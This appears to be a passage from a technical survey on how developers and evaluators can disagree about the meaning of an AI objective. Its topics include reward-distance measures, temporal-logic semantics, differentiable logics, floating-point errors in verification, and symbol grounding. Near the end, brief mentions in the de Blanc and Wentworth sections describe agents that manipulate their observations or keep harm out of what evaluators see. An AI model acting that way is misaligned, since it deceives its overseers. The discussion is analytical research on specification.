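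"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tests measures of the difference between reward functions on 49,152 pairs in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC, a modest improvement. The details of a measure matter a great deal, since changing how size and distance were measured after EPIC's first step reduced its correlation to 0.052.

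In small environments a computer can calculate STARC distances exactly, but in large ones it has to estimate them from samples. The same paper reports such estimates for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The original reward function and a shaped copy have a true distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimated distance from the original was 1.26 for a function with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random function and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, so a developer and an evaluator could use such estimates to see which of several reward functions is closest to theirs, but not to confirm that two functions are the same.

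### What no reward table can ask for

So far we have assumed that some reward function captures what the developer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) tests this assumption for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Abel and colleagues considered three types of task in that paper: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of runs of fixed length. For each type, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

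For example, suppose the robot passes through two aisles, one after the other, and can keep left or right in each. Workers can get used to either side, so left-left and right-right are both acceptable, but switching sides is not. If the state records only which aisle the robot is in, the return is a number for its side in the first aisle plus a number for its side in the second. No reward table can then rank left-left above left-right and also right-right above right-left, because the first requires left to add more to the return than right in the second aisle, and the second requires the opposite.

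One remedy is to let the state record which side the robot took in the first aisle. The developer can then reward it for taking the same side again, but the developer and the evaluator must also agree on what a state records. Another remedy is to give more than one number at each step. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards of this kind can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In the aisles, the first number could be +1 for going left in the first aisle and −1 for going left in the second, and the second number could be the negative of the first. Ignoring discounting, the robot takes the same side in both aisles exactly when neither total falls below zero.

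*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other, because both always earn the same reward. This is harmless if only actual behaviour matters, but a warehouse operator might care what a robot would do in an emergency it normally avoids.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has a Markov reward and construct one if it does. These algorithms would be very useful to a developer, but they require a finite environment that the developer knows precisely.

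Other languages for objectives have their own limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani et al., 2023) compares 17 of them, including linear temporal logic and multi-objective rewards, and orders them by what they can express. Discounted rewards, for example, cannot express F(dock), which treats all docking times as equally good and never docking as worse. A run that docks after a million steps can be identical until then to one that never docks, so their returns are almost equal. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning rewards from data still assume that the objective is Markov.

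### What experts write

Even when a suitable reward function exists, people may not write it. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward function in a one-hour session. The task was set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, at which it was not hungry.

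Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have used the true score, which was 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards.

The researchers then computed the best policy for each participant's reward function and discount, and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the true score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So although the experts knew exactly what the task was, 53% of them wrote an objective that did not specify it correctly.

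One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible as a judgement of how good each state is. When the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 0.7 more per step by eating than by standing at the water, but 1.3 less per step while walking back hungry and thirsty. It becomes thirsty after ten steps on average and spends nine of them getting to the food, so it rarely eats for long enough to make the trip worthwhile.

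Most participants (83%) described their choices as this one did, by weighing how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The experts treated each number as a rating of a single state, whereas the algorithm adds the numbers up over a run. Their reading as developers differed from the formal definition of the return, and an evaluator who read the four numbers the same way would probably have approved them.

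Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents scored. They repeated this with different discounts and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5. These low values can't be attributed entirely to the discount's role in the objective, because the discount also affects how quickly an agent learns. Changing only the learning rate, which doesn't change the objective, gave a correlation of just 0.11.

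The participants' choices show the same dependence on the learner. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward function tuned in this way partly reflects the algorithm it was tuned for. If an evaluator uses it to score a different algorithm, a low score may be a poor measure of how well that algorithm does the task.

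The study covers only one small grid, and a developer would normally have more than an hour. However, the participants had an exact measure of success to work from, and Booth and colleagues note that such a measure is hard to specify for many tasks.

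## When one formula has several semantics

A reward table leaves the discount and the environment unstated, and people who write a temporal-logic formula often don't state which semantics it uses. Logicians have published several exact semantics for the same symbols, and the same run can satisfy a formula under one and violate it under another.

### Runs that end

LTL interprets formulas over infinite traces, but evaluators can examine only finite logs. LTLf, the finite-trace version, has the same grammar but different semantics. The table is based on Greenman and colleagues' comparison of the two. X means "next", steps start at 0, and N is the last step of a finite trace. A formula holds from step j if it is true of the trace from j onward.

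| Formula | LTL | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds from every step | x holds from every step up to N |
| F(x) | x holds from some step | x holds from some step up to N |
| X(x) | x holds from step 1 | step 1 exists, and x holds from it |
| x U y | y holds from some step, and x holds from every step before it | y holds from some step up to N, and x holds from every step before it |

These additions change what some formulas mean. If "red" is true when a light is on, G(X(red)) in LTL means that the light is on at every step after the first. In LTLf no trace satisfies it, because X requires a next step and the last step has none. LTLf therefore also has a "weak next", which is true at the last step regardless of the formula it applies to.

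The formula G(F(a)) changes even more. On an infinite trace, it means that a keeps coming true forever. On a finite trace, a must be true at or after every step, including the last, so the formula means that a is true at the last step. Suppose a developer tells a robot to patrol two aisles by writing G(F(left)) and G(F(right)). If the evaluator applies LTLf to the logs, every patrol fails, because the robot would have to finish in both aisles at once.

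Bauer and Haslum explain in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that automated planners usually treat a finite trace as if its last state repeated forever, and then apply ordinary LTL. This makes sense in classical planning, which assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world. Bauer and Haslum prove that this convention agrees with the finite-trace semantics on every formula without a "next" operator.

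The two semantics can give different results when a formula uses "next". One of their examples requires that whenever p is true, q is true at the next step, and whenever q is true, p is true at the next step. On a finite trace, neither p nor q can ever be true, because each requires the other at the next step and the trace eventually runs out of steps. If the last state repeats forever, a one-state trace where both are true satisfies the formula.

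Some formulas compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, but the last step of a log has no next value. In *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues use a default value there. Suppose the warehouse requires that the robot's speed never rise by more than 0.2 metres per second in one step, and a log ends with the robot standing still. The robot passes if the default speed is 0 and fails if it is 5. Bombardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of default is arbitrary and recommend writing such conditions so that they apply only where a next step exists.

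### The robot beside a person

The warehouse robot's rewritten objective has three parts: G(near implies slow), G(F(not-near)) and F(dock). Suppose the robot never moves fast near anyone and reaches its dock. A person then walks up, and the log ends with the robot slow and the person still beside it.

This run fails under LTLf because "slow U not-near" needs a step with nobody near before the log ends. On finite traces, G(F(not-near)) requires only that nobody is near at the last step, whereas on infinite traces it requires people to keep leaving. If the evaluator had stopped recording a minute later, after the person had walked off, the same robot could have passed. Extending the log by repeating its last state forever doesn't help, because the person then never leaves.

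Engineers who monitor running systems often prefer a three-valued semantics called LTL3. A monitor that uses it returns "true" if every infinite continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The person beside the robot may leave or stay forever, so the verdict here is "inconclusive". A four-valued version, RV-LTL, splits the inconclusive cases into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the trace so far satisfies the formula under the finite-trace semantics.

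The developer might also have intended the weak form of "until", usually written W, and the choice matters for this run. The formula x W y is true if x U y is true or if x stays true. Greenman and colleagues found readers who confused the two forms, including one at a research symposium on finite-trace logic.

| Semantics | Strong "until" | Weak "until" |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf | fails | passes |
| Last state repeated forever | fails | passes |
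| Three-valued | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Four-valued | possibly false | possibly true |

Three-valued monitoring avoids a premature verdict, but it checks only part of the robot's objective. It can never return "true" for the robot's formula, because the robot may still move fast near a person later. It returns "false" as soon as that happens. It cannot return "false" on the grounds that a person has not left or the robot has not docked, since both could still happen. The monitor therefore gives the same verdicts as it would for G(near implies slow) alone, and an evaluator who relies on it has not tested the other two requirements.

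None of these semantics suits every log. If the robot switches off at the end of a shift, LTLf is reasonable, because nothing more will happen. If the log is an extract from continuing operation, failing the robot for what was happening when the recording stopped seems unfair, and a verdict of "inconclusive" is more accurate. The developer and the evaluator should agree on what the end of a log means before they choose a semantics.

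### Scores instead of verdicts

A verdict of pass or fail gives a learning system little guidance on how to improve. Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes real-valued signals such as distance and speed, and it has a quantitative semantics that scores how well a run satisfies a formula. Suppose the rule is that the robot must always either keep at least 2 metres from people or move at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If d is the distance and v the speed, the score is

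min over time of max(d − 2, 0.5 − v)

Each inequality's score is its margin. "Or" takes the larger score, since satisfying one side is enough, and "always" takes the smallest score over time, since one violation breaks the rule. A positive final score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it does not.

In a steady run of 100 steps, a person is always 1 metre away and the robot moves at 0.4 metres per second, so the margin is always 0.1. In a second run of 100 steps, the person is 3 metres away for 98 steps while the robot moves at 1 metre per second, which gives a margin of 1. For the other two steps, the person is 1.5 metres away and the robot moves at 0.8 metres per second, so both conditions fail and the margin is −0.3.

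| | Steady run | Run with a brief breach |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average margin | 0.1 | 0.974 |
| Boolean verdict | passes | fails |

If the developer trains the robot on the average margin, training will strongly favour the run with the breach. An evaluator who applies the formula's Boolean semantics will fail that run. Both can truthfully say they used the same formula, because the developer changed only how "always" combines the margins.

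The developer has a reason to avoid the minimum. It depends only on the worst step, so improving any of the other 99 steps leaves the score unchanged and gives the learner no credit. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in terms of "shadow-lifting", a property that the minimum lacks. A conjunction has this property if its score goes up when the score of any one of its parts goes up.

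Péter Várnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proposed another remedy in 2020, a smoother "and" for STL. If the smallest margin is negative, their score is that margin times a positive factor that depends on all the margins. If the smallest margin is positive, the score is a weighted average of the margins, with more weight on the small ones. Either way, the score has the same sign as the minimum, so a developer can have a smoother training signal without changing which runs pass. If we treat "always" as one long conjunction and set their smoothing parameter to 1, the steady run scores 0.1 and the run with the breach scores about −0.18. As the parameter grows, the score approaches the plain minimum, which Affeldt and colleagues confirmed with a machine-checked proof.

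Even the plain minimum depends on choices, such as units, that do not affect the Boolean verdict. A robot that drives at full speed but stays 2.2 metres from people scores 0.2, and one that passes them at 0.1 metres per second scores 0.4. If the developer measures distance in centimetres, the first scores 20 and the second still scores 0.4. Both robots satisfy the rule with either unit, but their ranking reverses.

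### One syntax, several loss functions

The same issue arises when developers train neural networks to satisfy logical requirements. Training usually reduces a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing, and a differentiable logic turns a formula into such a function. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a common syntax for several of these logics, which makes it easy to see how differently they interpret the same formula.

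Three of the semantics come from fuzzy logic, where a statement's degree of truth runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one network satisfies requirements A and B to degree 0.6 each, while a second satisfies A to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.9. Which network scores higher on "A and B" depends on the logic.

| Logic | Value of "A and B" | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
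| Product | a × b | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In some semantics, even "A and A" is not equivalent to "A". In product logic, if A has degree 0.6, then "A and A" has degree 0.36. In DL2, a logic designed for machine learning, "and" adds penalties, so stating a requirement twice doubles its penalty. A developer who repeats a rule for emphasis, or merges two documents that both contain it, changes what the network learns, but an evaluator who reads the text as ordinary logic will see no difference.

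A perfect score does not guarantee in every semantics that the formula is true. Ślusarz and colleagues call a logic sound if every formula with a perfect score is provable in a standard logical system. They list Gödel logic, product logic and DL2 as sound, but not Łukasiewicz logic or STL. In Łukasiewicz logic, "if A then B" gets a perfect score whenever B is at least as true as A, even if both are only partly true. STL has a different problem because its scores have no natural maximum. The statement 3 ≤ 5 scores 2, while 3 = 3 scores 0, which is on the border between true and false.

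Soundness doesn't guarantee that every true formula gets a perfect score. In Gödel logic, "it is not the case that 5 ≤ 3" gets less than a perfect score because 5 ≤ 3 gets partial credit as a near miss. Partial credit can make sense in training, but the resulting score is not what an evaluator means by a truth value.

"For all" causes more trouble. Robustness, a typical requirement, states that for all inputs within a small distance of a given image, the network's output changes by no more than a set amount. Ślusarz and colleagues interpret "for all" in terms of the worst input, but finding that input is difficult, and they used random sampling instead in their preliminary experiments on handwritten digits. Random samples may easily miss a small region of inputs that breaks the requirement, whereas a verifier that checks the original formula has to take that region into account.

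Under their interpretation of "for all", splitting a sentence at "and" can also change its degree. Suppose there are just two inputs, A has degree 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second, and B has the reverse. In product logic, "A and B" has degree 0.5 on both inputs, so "for all inputs, A and B" has degree 0.5. But "for all inputs, A, and for all inputs, B" has degree 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The two sentences are equivalent in ordinary logic, but of the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compare, only Gödel's preserves the equivalence.

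Gödel logic looks best to a logician, but it relies on the minimum and so is awkward for training. Affeldt and colleagues compared a similar set of logics and found that none had every desirable property. This suggests that developers will keep training with semantics that differ from the evaluator's. That is acceptable if everyone treats the loss function as a tool for finding a good network and judges the network by the original formula.

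### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even if both parties use the original formula, they have to agree on what its numbers are. Mathematicians reason about real numbers, but computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1, which is what real arithmetic gives in either order.

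Many neural network verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, so a correct proof about the mathematical network can be wrong about the one that runs. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this is a practical problem. They took a trained network and a complete verifier, which in principle can always either prove a property or find a counterexample, and efficiently searched for inputs that contradicted the verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier, which may fail to settle a question, gave wrong results. An adversary could exploit such errors deliberately, so an evaluator can't dismiss them all as rare rounding accidents.

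The field's standard language for such properties, VNN-LIB, originally gave people no way to state which arithmetic they meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several defects in version 1.0. That version also had no formal semantics, and because it had no formal grammar, different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language. A VNN-LIB property refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) had already pointed out that ONNX lacks a formal semantics too.

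Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, a system of number types and a formal semantics. The semantics defines a file as a question about whether some input makes all its assertions true. In verification competitions the assertions describe a counterexample, so the network has the desired property if no such input exists. Somebody who took the assertions as the requirement itself would think the file meant the opposite.

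A file must now declare the type of each network's inputs and outputs. If it declares them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the question is about the network as it runs. If it declares them as "real", the author permits the verifier to use real arithmetic and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running network. Roy and colleagues could have declared verifiers that use real arithmetic non-compliant, but that would have excluded many existing tools. Their compromise is sensible because it lets the evaluator see which question the verifier answered.

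Roy and colleagues define the new semantics relative to a "network theory", which lists what any file format has to supply, including the function that each network computes and the meaning of its arithmetic. VNN-LIB can therefore stay the same when ONNX changes, but somebody still has to supply the theory for ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of part of ONNX, and as of 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues stress that people should record the ONNX version along with the VNN-LIB version, which they sometimes omit.

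The field's annual competition shows how organisers handle these problems in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every main-track benchmark came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Most tools could handle most of these files, and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not recognise.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance. Suppose a network's output must stay below 0.5, and its highest possible output is 0.49995. One tool can prove that the network never reaches 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool can offer the input that produces 0.49995 as a counterexample. Both answers count as correct even though they contradict each other, because the tolerance changes the property being checked.

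Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software that runs ONNX files. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points, compared with the 10 points a correct answer earns. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but its answer does not count against tools that claimed a proof. In the example above, both tools would again earn full points, but the organisers would no longer treat the near miss as proof that the network violates the property.

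Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The organisers' calculation also uses floating-point numbers, so it can differ from the real-number mathematics that many tools assume. Using one fixed software setup makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but a different implementation could produce a different verdict for outputs extremely close to the limit.

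## Connecting formal terms to the world

The developer and the evaluator can disagree about whether a run satisfies the objective if they record different distances for the same person. This can happen even when they agree on the semantics of the robot's formula, what the end of a log means and the arithmetic, and have checked every distance the warehouse can record to confirm that they both count a person as near at 150 centimetres or less.

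### One run, two detectors

The developer measures the distance with a laser scanner at the centre of the robot. The evaluator uses ceiling cameras and measures from the robot's outer edge, 40 centimetres from its centre. Both take a reading once a second. A worker walks past while the robot is driving fast, and the robot then docks.

| Second | Robot | Developer's distance | Developer's "near" | Evaluator's distance | Evaluator's "near" |
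|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 260 cm | no | 220 cm | no |
| 1 | fast | 180 cm | no | 140 cm | yes |
| 2 | fast | 170 cm | no | 130 cm | yes |
| 3 | fast | 250 cm | no | 210 cm | no |
| 4 | at dock | 400 cm | no | 360 cm | no |

Nobody is ever near in the developer's log, so the first half of the objective holds at every step. The robot also reaches its dock, so the run passes. Somebody is near at second 1 in the evaluator's log and the robot is not slow, so the run fails. The results differ even though both instruments worked correctly and both parties applied the same formula with the same threshold.

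The developer and evaluator could settle this run by choosing one point to measure from, but other choices would remain. "Always" covers only the recorded steps. If a worker steps within 140 centimetres for half a second, a log with ten readings per second records it, but a log with one reading per second does not if the step falls between readings. A scanner at ankle height detects a standing worker's legs but may miss a worker on a ladder. They would also have to decide who counts as a person, because a detector trained on photographs of pedestrians may label a forklift and its driver as a vehicle.

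### Symbols that need more than symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines it as the problem of how an AI system's representations can be meaningful in themselves, regardless of how outsiders interpret them. Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a character, then the characters in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them refers to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to formal representations such as first-order logic. If a developer defines "near" in terms of "distance" and "person", the reader still needs to know what those two terms refer to.

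Harnad also proposed a solution, outlined in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). The senses first produce iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the signals they receive from objects. The system reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features it needs to identify a kind of thing. Together, these non-symbolic representations ground a small set of elementary symbols, which can be combined to define others. In the warehouse, a camera image would be roughly iconic, and the features a detector uses to separate people from shelves would be categorical. Once "person" is grounded, the developer can define "crowd" in words.

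It is doubtful that this gives a machine meanings of its own. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) says that none of the many proposed solutions really explains how a symbol comes to be about something. But the developer and the evaluator only need their two detectors to sort the same scenes in the same way, even if the robot doesn't understand "person". As with Maddy and the sprinters, adding sentences may never expose a difference, but showing both detectors a forklift driver could.

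The web post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* presents a more pessimistic view. It says that people can write formal goals about Go or a database, since those are already formal systems, but questions whether anybody can do so for "I have coffee". Defining that goal in terms of atoms would be like defining "cat" in terms of pixels, which no engineer would attempt. If nobody can write such goals, the post argues, theorems about them have no bearing on the real world.

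For a warehouse robot, "dock" can mean that a switch is closed, which is nearly as formal as a database entry. "Near" can mean that a particular scanner reads 150 centimetres or less. Developers and evaluators would then read the terms the same way, but "near" would refer to the scanner's reading rather than the actual distance. A robot with a dirty lens could therefore satisfy the objective while brushing past people.

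### From metres to network inputs

Even when people agree on an instrument, software often changes its readings before a neural network receives them. An embedding function converts quantities that people understand, such as distances in metres, into unitless inputs, often between 0 and 1. People care about the original quantities, but verification tools prove things about the converted inputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two.

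They illustrate it with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, a sensor measures its distance from the centre line, and a neural network adjusts its sideways velocity. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the readings that matter run from −3.25 to 3.25. If x is the current reading, y the previous one and c(x, y) the controller's output, the car stays on the road as long as

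|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

for all readings in that range. The network, however, receives (x + 4)/8 instead of x, and the same for y. If a and b are the converted readings and f is the network, a verifier has to prove that

|f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

for all a and b from 0.09375 to 0.90625. An expert on cars could check the first statement but would struggle with the second. The second also depends on the conversion. If another team used (x + 5)/10, an input of 0.90625 would stand for a reading of about 4.06 metres, which is off the road. The same inequality about inputs would then make a different claim about the car.

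The complete argument needs a proof that any controller with the property stated in metres keeps the car on the road, a proof that the network has the property stated in terms of its inputs, and a proof that connects the two properties. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides the proof, work well for reasoning about the car, and automated verifiers work well for reasoning about the network, but neither is well suited to connecting the two properties. Engineers therefore tend to write the specification three times, once for the training software and once for each kind of prover, and judge informally that the versions match.

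In the Vehicle language, developers write the specification once, in metres, and a compiler produces the other versions. This is useful because developers and evaluators can both read the statement that people care about. But Vehicle starts from quantities that people can already interpret, such as measurements and images. A formula can convert an image into network inputs, but nobody has a formula for how a real worker will appear in an image. In the car example, an assumption about sensor error covers the step from the world to the measurement. If rain doubles the error, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car.

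### When the system's model changes

A developer can choose the terms in which a system represents the world, but a system that learns may replace them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem. An ontology here is the set of states or objects that an agent's model contains. If the developer defined the agent's goal in terms of the original ontology, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new one.

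In de Blanc's worked example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four cells in a row. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new cell, a probability distribution over the old cells. A new cell's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He also looks for a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other. If the agent translates its new position into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. Translation should also preserve what the agent expects to observe.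 A program adjusts both maps to reduce the mismatch, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The best of ten runs gave this φ.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

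The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

The two models do not match perfectly, though. If the agent moves right from the middle cell, the new model predicts that it will arrive in cell 4. Going through the old model gives that result a probability of only about 0.36, and wrongly gives the right end a probability of about 0.5. De Blanc says the agent can nearly recover its initial information after translating from one model to the other and back. This overstates the recovery, since his own figures give the middle cell a probability of only 0.276 of returning to itself.

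If the old goal had instead been to stand in cell 3, φ would give a utility of 1 to the new cell 4 and about 0.5 to the new cell 3. This would satisfy a developer who meant "one step from the right end", but an evaluator who meant "third from the left" would want the agent in the new cell 3. Both descriptions refer to the same cell in the four-cell corridor, so the developer and evaluator could have compared verdicts on every possible state without disagreeing until the fifth cell was added.

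De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a fixed set of actions and observations. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of the agent's observations, which do not change with the ontology. He rejects this because an observation is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may manipulate it.

### Counting diamonds

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial from the Arbital website, applies the same question to physics. In its example, programmers want a machine with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define because diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

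The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their machine's model, each atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to, and carbon is type 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The machine considers only universes made of such objects.

Experiments then reveal nuclear physics. None of the machine's hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits the data may be a universe of atoms without nuclei that contains an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer, and its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict. Allowing hypotheses with nuclei would not help by itself, because the utility function would find no type-6 objects in them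 and return 0.

The sensible repair is to redefine carbon in terms of nuclei, which the tutorial calls utility rebinding. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but some have seven or eight, and the original programmers had no reason to decide whether those counted. The developer could include them and the evaluator exclude them, and both could claim to follow the original formula.

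The tutorial compares this to someone who has met only humans and things like rocks, and then discovers chimpanzees. The word "person" used to be easy to apply, but now she has to decide how much chimpanzees matter. Studying their brains will help, but the answer also depends on her values. The machine could ask its programmers what they want, but it may be unable to find them if the definition of "programmer" also relies on the old atoms.

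### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* finds the same difficulty in people's own models. A latent variable is something that a model infers rather than observes. Our eyes receive light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Most human goals concern the actual values of latent variables. For example, a person who wants strangers to be happy wants more than convincing pictures of happy strangers. But some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world, so it is unclear what would satisfy someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

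The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a given model, and to say what "corresponds" means. An AI that plans with a human's model inherits the human's mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that matches the human's terms.

Asking people for judgements doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if they see mass graves, but they cannot object to killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Similarly, an evaluator who judges a system only by its logs cannot object to harm that the logs don't record.

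Wentworth thinks that some latent variables refer to real patterns. You can learn something about other trees by looking at one, and an alien with a very different model could notice this too.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each model contains its own latent variable, written Λ. The theorem relies on two conditions.

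- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and X₂ alone also determines it.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so one can measure it from either portion. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

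The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and that both their latents mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent on their own, Bob's latent determines it too, because any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent. Conversely, Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂. If both agents use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's.

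For example, suppose a box contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it in two batches of 11. Alice's latent is which coin was picked. It mediates exactly between the batches, because once she knows the coin, seeing the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. It is also very nearly redundant, because if she guesses the coin from the majority result in either batch alone, she is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

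Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. One batch leaves an average of about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about which coin was used. Under their result for approximate conditions, the errors for the two batches add, so any latent of Bob's that mediates exactly leaves at most about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Bob may never have thought about which coin it was, but if his latent is the full list of results from the first batch, Alice can identify her coin by counting the heads.

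Their own example is harder. A coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the coin is tossed in batches of 1,000. The question is which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half.

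"Mostly heads" is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between batches. Even if you know that the coin lands mostly heads, seeing 900 heads in one batch should make you expect about 900 in the next. The coin's bias does mediate, though a batch reveals it only approximately.

### What the theorem offers "near"

Suppose the developer and the evaluator have agreed where to measure from, and X₁ is the laser's reading and X₂ the camera's. The distance is plausibly an approximate natural latent. Either instrument gives it to within a few centimetres, and if you know the true distance, knowing the laser's error helps little in predicting the camera's. Fog that affects both instruments would break mediation. "Near" is more like "mostly heads". Both instruments give the same answer except around 150 centimetres, but "near" leaves out most of what the readings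 have in common.

There is therefore some reason to expect that the evaluator's system contains enough information to recover the distance, even if its design is very different. But the theorem gives no reason to choose 150 centimetres over 160. It also shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

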